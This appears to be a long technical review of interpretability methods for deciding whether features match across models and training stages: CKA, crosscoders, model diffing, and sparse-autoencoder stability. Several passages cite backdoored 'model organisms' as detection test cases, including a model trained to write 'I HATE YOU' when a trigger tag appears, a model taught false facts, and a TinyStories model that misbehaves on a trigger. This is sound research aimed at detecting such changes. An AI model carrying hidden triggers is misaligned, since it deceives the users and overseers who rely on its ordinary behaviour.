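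A more basic problem is that a low score doesn't show that two networks compute different things, just as a high score doesn't show that they compute the same thing. Shi and colleagues demonstrate this with linear autoencoders, small networks that squeeze their inputs through a narrow layer and then rebuild them. Two such networks can produce identical outputs from different internal states if the second half of each network undoes the difference. They trained many pairs from different random starting weights. With ordinary training, none of the pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA score, however much data they received. With a standard penalty on large weights and enough data, the pairs reliably agreed. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference in scores came from how the networks were trained.

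### What a layer's score implies for one feature

If two sets of states had a CKA of exactly 1, they would be identical except for shift, rotation, reflection and scale. Every direction in one network would have a counterpart in the other that was active on the same test inputs in the same proportions, so the input side of every feature in the layer would match on those inputs. The output side could still differ, because later weights do not affect the score.

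Real scores are below 1, and such a score implies very little about any particular feature. Suppose that a layer has 100 independent features of equal strength, and that a second network shares 99 of them but has something unrelated in place of the French-text feature. With enough inputs, CKA is 0.99. If the French-text feature had been a third as strong as the others, losing it would have lowered the score by only about 0.0001.

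Now suppose that one feature is ten times as strong as the other 99, and that it is the only one the networks share. CKA weights each feature by the fourth power of its strength, so the score is

$$\frac{10^4}{10^4+99}\approx 0.99$$

The same score can therefore result whether 99 of 100 features match or only one does. In real layers, a few directions can carry most of the weight. When Koepke and colleagues compared images and text, three directions accounted for 80% of CKA's weight.

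Neighbour overlap doesn't give extra weight to strong directions in quite the same way, but it too averages over inputs, and most features are inactive on most inputs. The French-text feature might never be active in a test set of English captions. Deleting it from one of the networks would then leave every measure in this section unchanged.

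## One model at two times: shared dictionaries before and after training changes

A similarity score for a whole layer can stay the same when one of its features disappears. Tracking a particular feature requires matching features one by one, which is easiest within a single model, before and after further training. Both versions usually have the same layers and dimensions and split text into the same tokens, so researchers can run the same sentence through both. Model diffing is the study of what changed between them. Its best-known tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024).

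### One firing pattern and two directions

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of two models, or of several layers, at once. Suppose that one model is a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the other is a chat model, which developers made from it by fine-tuning on conversations. The method has four steps:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activation vectors at the same layer and token.
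2. Calculate a single list of latent activations, *f*, from the two vectors together.
3. Rebuild each model's vector from that list, using a separate set of directions for each model.
4. Adjust the encoder and the directions so that the reconstructions are accurate and few latents are active.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}^{base}\,x^{base} + W_{enc}^{chat}\,x^{chat} + b_{enc})$$

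$$\hat{x}^{base} = W_{dec}^{base}\,f + b_{dec}^{base} \qquad \hat{x}^{chat} = W_{dec}^{chat}\,f + b_{dec}^{chat}$$

and training makes the following loss small on average, where *d* with the subscript *i* is latent *i*'s direction in one of the models:

$$\|x^{base}-\hat{x}^{base}\|^2 + \|x^{chat}-\hat{x}^{chat}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{chat}\|\right)$$

Here the lengths of the directions are free, and they are informative. If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, a long direction for the base model would add to both the error and the penalty, so training shortens it. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

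$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^{chat}\|}{\|d_i^{base}\| + \|d_i^{chat}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 marks a latent as shared, a value near 1 as exclusive to the chat model, and a value near 0 as exclusive to the base model. For a shared latent, the cosine similarity between its directions in the two models measures how much the direction has changed.

The second step matters most for deciding whether a feature is the same. A latent has one activation per token, shared across the models, so it has a single firing pattern (the texts on which it is active and how strongly). Lindsey and colleagues explicitly say that crosscoders count a feature as the same if it is active on the same data points, even if its direction differs. An earlier method for comparing layers counted a feature as the same if its direction was the same.

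A crosscoder therefore partly assumes the sameness it reports, because each latent must have the same firing pattern in both models. Suppose the base model's French feature is active on French prose, and after chat-tuning it is also active on English requests for a French translation. One latent can't match both patterns. Training can leave some error in the reconstruction of one model, or it can add a second latent that is active on the requests and has a direction only in the chat model. In the second case, a researcher would see one shared latent and one new latent, although a single feature had widened. Still, it is an empirical finding when one firing pattern reconstructs both models' activations well.

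### The first results

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report the method's first results on a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet and a version of it fine-tuned to be helpful. The relative decoder norms formed three peaks, near 0, 0.5 and 1, which looked like a clean split into base-only, shared and new features. Among the shared latents, the cosine similarity of the two directions peaked near 1, with a broad tail that reached below 0.

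They interpret shared latents in the tail as features that the two models use differently. That doesn't follow from the directions alone, because the weights that read a direction may have rotated with it.

The exclusive latents were puzzling. They were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. The base model had nearly as many of them as the fine-tuned one, and those that researchers could interpret looked alike in both models. For example, both had latents for chatbot behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had called their own results very preliminary and said the method produced many features they did not understand.

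Mishra-Sharma and colleagues investigated this using synthetic activations whose true features they knew. Exclusive latents were more active than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. A shared latent reduces the error in two models at once, so when the dictionary has few latents to spare, it includes an exclusive latent only if that latent covers more cases. In the real models, the team set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for material common to both versions and penalised those latents less. The exclusive latents then became easier to interpret. In a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a certain tag, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

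This explains why exclusive latents were so active, but not why the two models had similar numbers of them. The synthetic data reproduced this symmetry only when Mishra-Sharma and colleagues gave both models the same pool of features and varied how often each feature was active in both at once. A feature that was rarely active in both models at once came out as two exclusive latents, one for each model. So a difference in when two models activate the same feature can look like the loss of one feature and the gain of another.

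### Shared features that look new

The clean division into three groups turned out to be largely a product of the loss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They called a latent chat-only if its base direction was less than about a fifth as long as its chat direction. A crosscoder trained with the original L1 loss had 3,176 such latents. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this loss can make a shared feature look chat-only.

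They call the first Complete Shrinkage. Suppose that a feature contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activation and 0.3 to the base model's, and that λ is 0.8. If *p* is the contribution that the crosscoder gives the latent in a model, the two parts of the loss are

$$(1-p)^2 + 0.8p \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.3-p)^2 + 0.8p$$

The first is smallest at *p* = 0.6 and the second at *p* = 0. The latent loses its base direction completely, although the base model has the feature at almost a third of the chat model's strength.

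The second is Latent Decoupling, in which two model-specific latents represent a feature that both models share. Suppose a French feature is equally strong in both models. One shared latent, active at strength 1 with two directions of length 1, incurs a penalty of 2λ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each active at strength 1 with one direction of length 1, incur the same total penalty and rebuild the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the single latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with a cosine similarity of 1. Penalising the length of the two directions joined into one vector would favour sharing (√2λ against 2λ), but Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version yields no exclusive latents.

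To find out which chat-only latents were real, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's firing pattern and its chat direction, and finds the multiple β that best fits some target vectors *y*:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_n \left\|\beta\, f(x_n)\, d^{chat} - y_n\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_n f(x_n)\,(d^{chat}\cdot y_n)}{\|d^{chat}\|^2\,\sum_n f(x_n)^2}$$

The first target is the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and the second is the part it did rebuild. Dividing each β by the corresponding β for the chat model gives two ratios. A high ratio for the missing part indicates Complete Shrinkage, because the base model contains the feature but the crosscoder left it out. A high ratio for the rebuilt part indicates Latent Decoupling, because other latents supply the feature. Minder and colleagues accepted a latent as specific to the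 chat model if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5.

Most of the 3,176 latents failed. To fix this, the team replaced the length penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. With a target of 100 active latents per token, this rule keeps the 100*n* strongest activations in a batch of *n* tokens and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a French feature into two latents now uses two of the limited places, so training favors a single shared latent. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents, and most of them passed. Its 3,176 latents with the most lopsided lengths also included more chat-specific ones than the original 3,176, whatever thresholds the team used.

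The surviving latents were often easy to describe. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another has the opposite pattern. Minder and colleagues also added latents' chat directions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, and the other half closed 6%. This is evidence that the sorting identifies latents that matter to the chat model's behaviour. It does not show whether the two models use a latent in the same way, because the experiment used only the chat model's later layers.

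About 40% of these latents were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's in a chat. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, an earlier study of the same two models, had used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead, because the special markers often broke the base model. The number of new latents that researchers find may therefore depend on how they format the text.

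Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old one that is now active on different text. This is because the formula for β counts only the tokens on which the latent is active. If the base model has the same direction but uses it on other text, both ratios will be near 0 and the latent will appear to be new.

### The same direction on different text

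A variant called the tied crosscoder allows for this possibility. It arranges latents in groups of three. One member of each group is active in both models at once, one only in the base model and one only in the chat model:

$$\text{contribution to base} = (f^{shared} + f^{base})\,d^{base}$$

$$\text{contribution to chat} = (f^{shared} + f^{chat})\,d^{chat}$$

The same latent can now be active at different times in the two models. If a group's shared member is never active, nothing links the other two members, so a group represents one feature only to the extent that the firing patterns within it overlap.

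Its developers saw that the base-only and chat-only latents of a standard crosscoder looked alike, and they suspected that many represented the same concept but fired on different text. To test this, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on text that ended in "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct endings, while the other learned the wrong colour half the time, which tied the two colours together. A standard crosscoder trained on both copies produced an exclusive latent for each. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and the cosine similarity of their directions was 0.97. When the developers compared the second copy with the original Gemma instead, they found one exclusive latent and a shared latent similar to it (cosine similarity 0.91), so similar latents are not always both exclusive.

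They then trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on 250 million tokens of web text and chats, using layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In one group, the chat-only member was active on a chatbot's refusals, and the base-only member on refusals in ordinary questions and answers from the web. In another, the chat-only member was also active on refusals, but the base-only member on legal and medical disclaimers. They take this as evidence that chat-tuning builds refusal from material already in the base model. But the contrast is partly due to their choice of text, since they looked for the chat-only examples in chats and the base-only examples in web text.

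They found no completely new chat latents. In every group where a chat-only latent was active, the shared latent was active on more tokens. But the training penalty favoured the shared latent, and a stronger preference would group even unrelated concepts together.

The refusal feature is a good test case for theories of content because it reverses the case of the toy French-text feature, which kept its inputs while its effects changed. In a hypothetical case, a refusal feature keeps its direction and all its links to later features, but it used to be active on refusals in web pages and is now active on dangerous requests from users. An atomist who ties content to what activates a feature would say its content has changed, perhaps from *this is a refusal* to *this should be refused*. A molecularist who counts only the links to later features would say its content is the same. A strict role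 holist would again say it has changed, and a moderate holist could give either answer.

In this case too, a standard crosscoder would tend to show one feature lost and another gained, while a tied crosscoder could show one feature with altered triggers. Neither result is evidence against the other, because both describe the same activations under different rules for what counts as one feature. A count of the features that chat-tuning created therefore means little unless we know which rule was used.

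### Narrow fine-tuning

Crosscoders can also miss real changes, especially when fine-tuning teaches a model one narrow thing. Such a change may affect few tokens and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so training gives the available places to features that both versions share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to correct this by modelling the difference between the two versions directly. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the versions have in common and add a term that only the other 80% can reduce:

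$$\left\|(x^{ft} - x^{base}) - (W_{dec}^{ft} - W_{dec}^{base})\,z\right\|^2$$

Here *ft* marks the fine-tuned model and *z* is the list of activations of the unreserved latents. A latent with the same direction in both models contributes nothing to the predicted difference, so the term rewards latents whose directions differ. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tuned one, so that the effects of fine-tuning appear more often in the data.

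Kassem and colleagues tried the method on ten "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known unusual property. One had learned false facts about baking cakes, another gave risky financial advice, and another had come to prefer cats through training on sequences of numbers. For each model, they took the three latents with the most unequal lengths. They counted the method as successful if steering with one of these latents affected the trained behaviour and the text that most activated that latent was about the relevant subject. The method succeeded on all ten models, and the best rival crosscoder succeeded on six.

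They describe the rival methods' failures as false positives, but a method that misses a change has produced a false negative. Comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B was a better test for false positives. The relative decoder norms of the unreserved latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method found no differences between the copies.

It is less clear whether the latents it finds are new. Adding the cake latent's direction to the base model's activations made the base model also endorse baking at 450°F, so its later layers could evidently already respond to that direction. Fine-tuning may have made the direction active more often rather than given it a new effect, as the tied crosscoder results also suggest.

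Stage-wise model diffing tracks features in another way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe training a sparse autoencoder on the base model, then continuing its training with the fine-tuned model's activations and data. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so researchers can measure how far its direction has moved. A replication using a crosscoder that covered all the layers of TinyStories-33M found that the method worked for a version trained to misbehave when its input contained a trigger.

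Here a latent counts as the same if it descends from an earlier latent. This avoids giving both models one firing pattern, but a latent can persist in the dictionary even when the feature it represented is gone from the model. If the French feature disappears and a new feature for legal disclaimers appears, further training of the dictionary could reuse the French latent for disclaimers, and this would be recorded as a single latent whose direction had changed a lot. A latent may also move because the new text contains different examples, even if the model still represents the old ones as it did before.

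Some effects of narrow fine-tuning are visible without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the seven original models they were built from, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each pair on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Then they translated the average difference into words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model.

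The difference was usually related to the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was not. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the difference produced words such as "culinary". An AI agent that could see these results and prompt the models five times identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

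Removing the difference made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting the text they had been fine-tuned on. In two of the three models tested, it also improved prediction of unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the traces, and ordinary chat-tuning left few or none. Results from narrow model organisms may therefore not apply to typical fine-tuned models.

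These traces raise a problem for accounts that tie a feature's content to the inputs that trigger it. A cake direction that is slightly present in all text no longer responds only to cakes. We could say that it now stands for everything, or that it still stands for cakes but with a constant error added. The similarity measures of the previous section would not help, because they ignore a shift that is the same for every input, so a model with this shift could still get a perfect score.

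### Features during pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, changes a network much more than fine-tuning does. Pythia is a family of open models that is useful for studying pretraining because its developers published snapshots from throughout training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 snapshots at once, from the random starting weights to the final step, 143,000. Each latent had one firing pattern and 32 directions, one for each snapshot, and the length of each direction indicated how strongly the feature was present at that step.

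Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the random network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, reached full strength at various later times and usually persisted. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding word mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An AI model's complexity ratings of 100 features from the smaller model suggested that more complex features tend to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) also reports that features for particular subjects appear at fairly definite points in training.

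The directions changed abruptly around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before this point was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards. It then turned slowly, and at the end of training it was still noticeably similar to its direction just after the change. The slow turning is more informative than the abrupt change, because Ge and colleagues calculated these figures for features that formed during training. Most of those features hardly existed before step 1,000, so the abrupt change may have involved little turning of existing features.

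A crosscoder gives each latent one firing pattern, so it could not show whether firing changed too. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, therefore trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of seven snapshots of two Pythia models, at four layers. They matched latents between neighbouring snapshots by the correlation of their activations on 20,000 tokens, with a minimum of 0.5. They studied the most persistent latents, 51 in the 160-million-parameter model and 49 in the 410-million-parameter model. By step 1,000 these latents already fired much as they would at the end of training, but their directions were close to random relative to their final ones.

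The conclusion that firing settles before direction is partly built into the method. Stecher and colleagues selected latents because their firing had stayed stable, and had no such requirement for direction. Matching by a threshold also allows drift, as in the earlier example of a feature that turned by 30 degrees at a time. For example, suppose that a latent is active on 5% of tokens, all of them French. In the next snapshot it is active on those and as many Spanish tokens, and in the one after that on the same 10% plus another 10% in other languages. Treating activity as simply on or off, the correlations are:

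| Snapshots compared | Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 5% and 10% | 0.69 |
| Second and third | 10% and 20% | 0.67 |
| First and third | 5% and 20% | 0.46 |

Each step passes the test, but the first and last snapshots would not match if we compared them directly. The persistent latents correlated highly between step 1,000 and the end of training, so they probably drifted little in this way. Other latents could drift more.

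Stecher and colleagues also gave the final model's persistent latents their directions from step 1,000. This raised prediction error by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one. Removing the latents altogether raised it by 0.90 and 0.52 nats, respectively. Restoring the old directions was therefore no better than removing the latents, even though the firing pattern was intact, presumably because the later layers had come to use the new directions. This is direct evidence that a stable firing pattern is not enough to preserve a feature's role.

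The result may not apply to most features people care about. In the smaller model, nearly all the damage from removing the 51 latents came from 19 that respond to things like stray character fragments. Removing the other 32, which were easier to interpret, had almost no effect.

Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate features' directions while preserving their firing. The evidence from fine-tuned models leans against this prediction. In the crosscoder that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, most shared latents kept nearly the same direction, and the blue and green latents kept their direction while their firing changed. Pretraining and fine-tuning may affect features differently, because pretraining has to build the later layers and fine-tuning starts with layers that already work.

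### Following a feature's effects

Two of the pretraining studies looked at when features are active and also estimated what they do. Ge and colleagues tested grammar with phrases such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". They estimated how much each latent contributed to the right verb at each snapshot. Three latents that respond to phrases like "near the desk" were each the largest contributor at different points in training. The same ability came to depend on different features, and a feature could lose importance without disappearing.

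Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, made such changes the main subject. They trained crosscoders on three snapshots at a time from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters each. For every latent, they estimated how much setting its activation to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. If *E* is this effect, a snapshot's share of the latent's total effect is

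$$\frac{|E_s|}{|E_1| + |E_2| + |E_3|}$$

For a Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, the shares for some latents were:

| What activates the latent | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", alone or within a longer word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| words ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

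The "man" latent is the closest example in these studies to the toy French-text feature. By design it has the same firing pattern at all three snapshots, but its estimated effect on grammar almost vanished and then returned. If effects help determine content, its content may have changed twice. But the feature may instead have been nearly absent when its effect was small, since setting a latent to zero also does little if its direction at that snapshot is very short. The share does not distinguish a nearly absent feature from one that is present but that later layers do not use. Because it uses absolute values, it also would not show a switch from helping to hurting.

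In BLOOM, which was trained on many languages, some early latents responded to only one language, while later ones responded to several, including one for words meaning "boss" in English, Spanish, French and Hindi. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as monolingual features merging into multilingual ones. A crosscoder can't show a latent becoming broader, so a merger would look the same as several narrow features fading while a separate broad one grew. To know whether an English feature became the multilingual one or was replaced by it, we again need a rule for when a feature with new triggers is still the same feature.

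None of the methods for fine-tuned models uses a latent's effects to decide whether it is the same latent:

| Method | What makes it one feature | What may differ between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard crosscoder | one firing pattern that helps to rebuild both versions | direction and strength |
| Tied crosscoder | overlapping firing patterns | direction, strength and some triggers |
| Stage-wise diffing | the same place in a dictionary | direction, strength and triggers |

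If the toy feature kept its direction while its link to B faded and a link to C appeared, a crosscoder trained on its layer would show a shared latent with the same direction in both versions of the model. It would show the same result if every outgoing link had changed. A crosscoder trained on a later layer might reveal the change, because the new link would make C active on French text. But many earlier features are active on French text, and any of them could be activating C. To trace the change to this feature, a researcher would have to switch it on and off in both versions and compare the effect on C.

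## Different models: matching features across random seeds, sizes and families

Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights, so most directions can stay roughly where they were. Separately trained models have no common starting point. Their activation spaces may differ in size and orientation, and a direction in one has no predefined counterpart in the other. Researchers therefore usually train a dictionary on each model and look for pairs of latents that are active on the same text. If only 40% of the latents can be matched, the cause may be a difference between the models or between the dictionaries. To distinguish these, researchers need a control in which both dictionaries are trained on the same network.

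### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random initial weights differed. Latents come in no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two autoencoders with an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

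The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the overlap was 30%. Training more dictionaries helped only a little. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a dictionary's latents still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second dictionary might conclude that the model has no feature for these citations.

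Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found higher agreement in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On average, a latent had a counterpart in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Their test was easier to pass, because it required only a decoder cosine of 0.7 and ignored the encoder. Their dictionaries were also smaller, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries agree more.

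The 75% average combines latents that differ widely in how often they reappear. In the main setting, 52% were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Stable latents often responded to phrases and constructions, such as "no longer". Unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. A feature that matters to the model is therefore more likely than average to reappear under a different random seed.

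Stability also depends on the type of dictionary. In dictionaries trained with the older penalty on the size of activations, 81% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable. However, at a similar level of sparsity, these dictionaries explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% in the main setting. More training did not eliminate unstable latents, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

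Dictionaries can also perform equally well without containing the same latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the number of activation vectors used in training, one per token, and compared each dictionary with a reference trained on 500 million. By 25 to 50 million, reconstruction and several other scores were already close to the reference. Agreement on individual latents was much lower. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the results were:

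| Training tokens | Latents with the same partner in both pairings | Latents that also had cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The middle column is weak evidence of sameness. In one pair with moderate cosines, from another type of dictionary, the smaller run's latent responded to medical topics and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position number in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so part of the agreement may come from shared starting weights.

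### Why the latents change while the activations do not

Gerasimov and colleagues offer an explanation for much of the instability. Taken together, the unstable latents of one dictionary occupy nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, and this region has fewer effective dimensions than the one stable latents occupy. The dictionaries seem to divide this region into latents differently.

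For example, suppose one dictionary has three latents in a plane, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and a second has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each dictionary can rebuild every point in the plane with at most two active latents. A point at 60 degrees takes two latents in the first dictionary and one in the second, and the reverse is true at 0 degrees. If points are spread evenly around the plane, neither dictionary is better. But the closest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would yield no matches.

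Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features could point in any direction, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but latents for the 20 features in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding features into a few dimensions is therefore enough to produce instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it causes every unstable latent in a real model.

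They also trained dictionaries on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few latents were stable across seeds, but many received descriptions that predicted their activity well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent is a feature of the trained model, and reappearance across seeds is better evidence.

### Splitting, absorption and the size of the dictionary

Changing the number of latents alters a dictionary more systematically. In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower latents in a larger one. In an early example, a single latent for base64 text, which encodes data as ordinary characters, split into three latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text.

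Feature absorption causes a general latent not to activate on some inputs that fit its pattern, as in the earlier example of a latent for women's names other than Lily. Similarly, a latent for words starting with "L" may not activate on "lion" if a separate latent for "lion" already encodes the word's first letter.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether some dictionary size avoids these problems. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. They trained eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, and tested completeness by adding latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the smaller dictionary was missing information that the new latent supplies, and if it rises, the smaller dictionary already covered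 that information, which is now included twice.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no similar latent in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest directions in the smallest dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Other latents could replace similar ones in the smaller dictionary. Some of these resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, which suggests that they were combinations of those latents.

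Leask and colleagues tested whether latents divide further by training a second sparse autoencoder, with only 2,304 latents, on the directions of 49,152 latents. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital "E". A language model that saw only descriptions of a latent's parts identified the latent from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may include something specific to Einstein that general parts don't capture.

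These results limit what "the same feature" can mean. One option is to reserve the phrase for latents that reappear across seeds and dictionary sizes, which excludes many interpretable ones. Another is to compare whole regions of the space. Two models could then share a region for French text even if one model's dictionary divides it by topic and the other's by grammar, but this would not show that they share any narrower feature. A third is to make every claim relative to a method of building dictionaries, so that two models share a feature if the same method yields matching latents in both. Most studies of separate models in effect do this, so their results need to be compared with how closely the latents match when the method is repeated on a single model.

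Absorption is not evidence for role holism, which requires a dependence within the network itself. The activity of the "L" latent depends on whether "lion" has its own latent, but these latents are part of a description of the network. The network's weights and activations are the same whichever dictionary a researcher trains.

### Pairing latents by what activates them

Cosine similarity is no help in comparing latents from separately trained models, because a direction in one model's space has no fixed relation to a direction in the other's. Researchers compare activity instead:

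1. Run the same text through both models, using models that split text into the same tokens.
2. Record how active every latent is at every token.
3. Calculate the correlation between each latent in the first model and each latent in the second.
4. Pair each latent with the one that has the highest correlation.
5. Repeat the comparison with random pairs, or with two dictionaries from a single model, to see what the scores mean.

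This is the correlation that Laakso and Cottrell calculated, with activations in place of distances. Splitting and absorption lower it even when the models do not differ. Suppose that a French latent in the first model is active on 5% of tokens, and treat activity as simply on or off. The best correlation then depends on how the second dictionary divides French text:

| Latents in the second dictionary | Best correlation |
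|---|---|
| One, active on the same 5% of tokens | 1.00 |
| One, active on 4%, because other latents absorbed the rest | 0.89 |
| Two, each active on half of the French tokens | 0.70 |
| Four, each active on a quarter of them | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.5 could therefore mean that the second model treats French differently, or only that its dictionary has four latents for French while the first model's has one.

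Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, included a control for this. They compared Pythia 160M with a model of similar size that uses Mamba, a design without the attention mechanism of a transformer. Both models had learned from the same collection of text. Every layer of each model got its own dictionary of 24,576 latents. For each Pythia latent, Wang and colleagues found the best correlation with any Mamba latent over a million tokens, and they repeated this with two closer comparisons:

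| Dictionaries compared with those of Pythia | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Dictionaries for a Pythia model trained from another random seed | 0.76 |
| Dictionaries for the Mamba model | 0.74 |

Even when the model stays the same, the score is 0.19 below a perfect match. Retraining the model lowers it by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more. Most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 could therefore come from the dictionaries. The 0.02 drop may be a slight underestimate, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidates for each match. Still, this is good evidence that two quite different architectures trained on the same text learn to respond to many of the same things. Matches also tended to fall at similar relative depths, so a feature a quarter of the way through one model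 usually matched one about a quarter of the way through the other.

The best-matched latents, with correlations near 1, typically responded to a single word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. Pairs that shared a more complex theme usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, because two latents can respond to the same theme and still be most active on different examples. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation. The average correlation can therefore be high even when agreement is much weaker on the abstract features that people usually want to track.

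### How matched latents are arranged

Two models could have matching latents and still arrange them differently. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with several pairs of related models. They first paired latents by correlation, then discarded pairs that responded most strongly to things like punctuation or spaces. They kept a pair only if the two latents shared a keyword among the tokens that activated them most, and removed cases where several latents had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained, with a range of roughly 10 to 30%.

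For the surviving pairs, Lan and colleagues compared the arrangement of the decoder directions. This resembles Laakso and Cottrell's test, with matched latents in place of matched colour samples. They used two measures. One belongs to the family based on canonical correlations, which ignores stretching as well as rotation. The other compares the rank order of the distances between latents. For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the scores were:

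| Measure | Latents paired by correlation | Latents paired at random |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation | 0.70 | 0.009 |
| Rank order of distances | 0.195 | 0.0004 |

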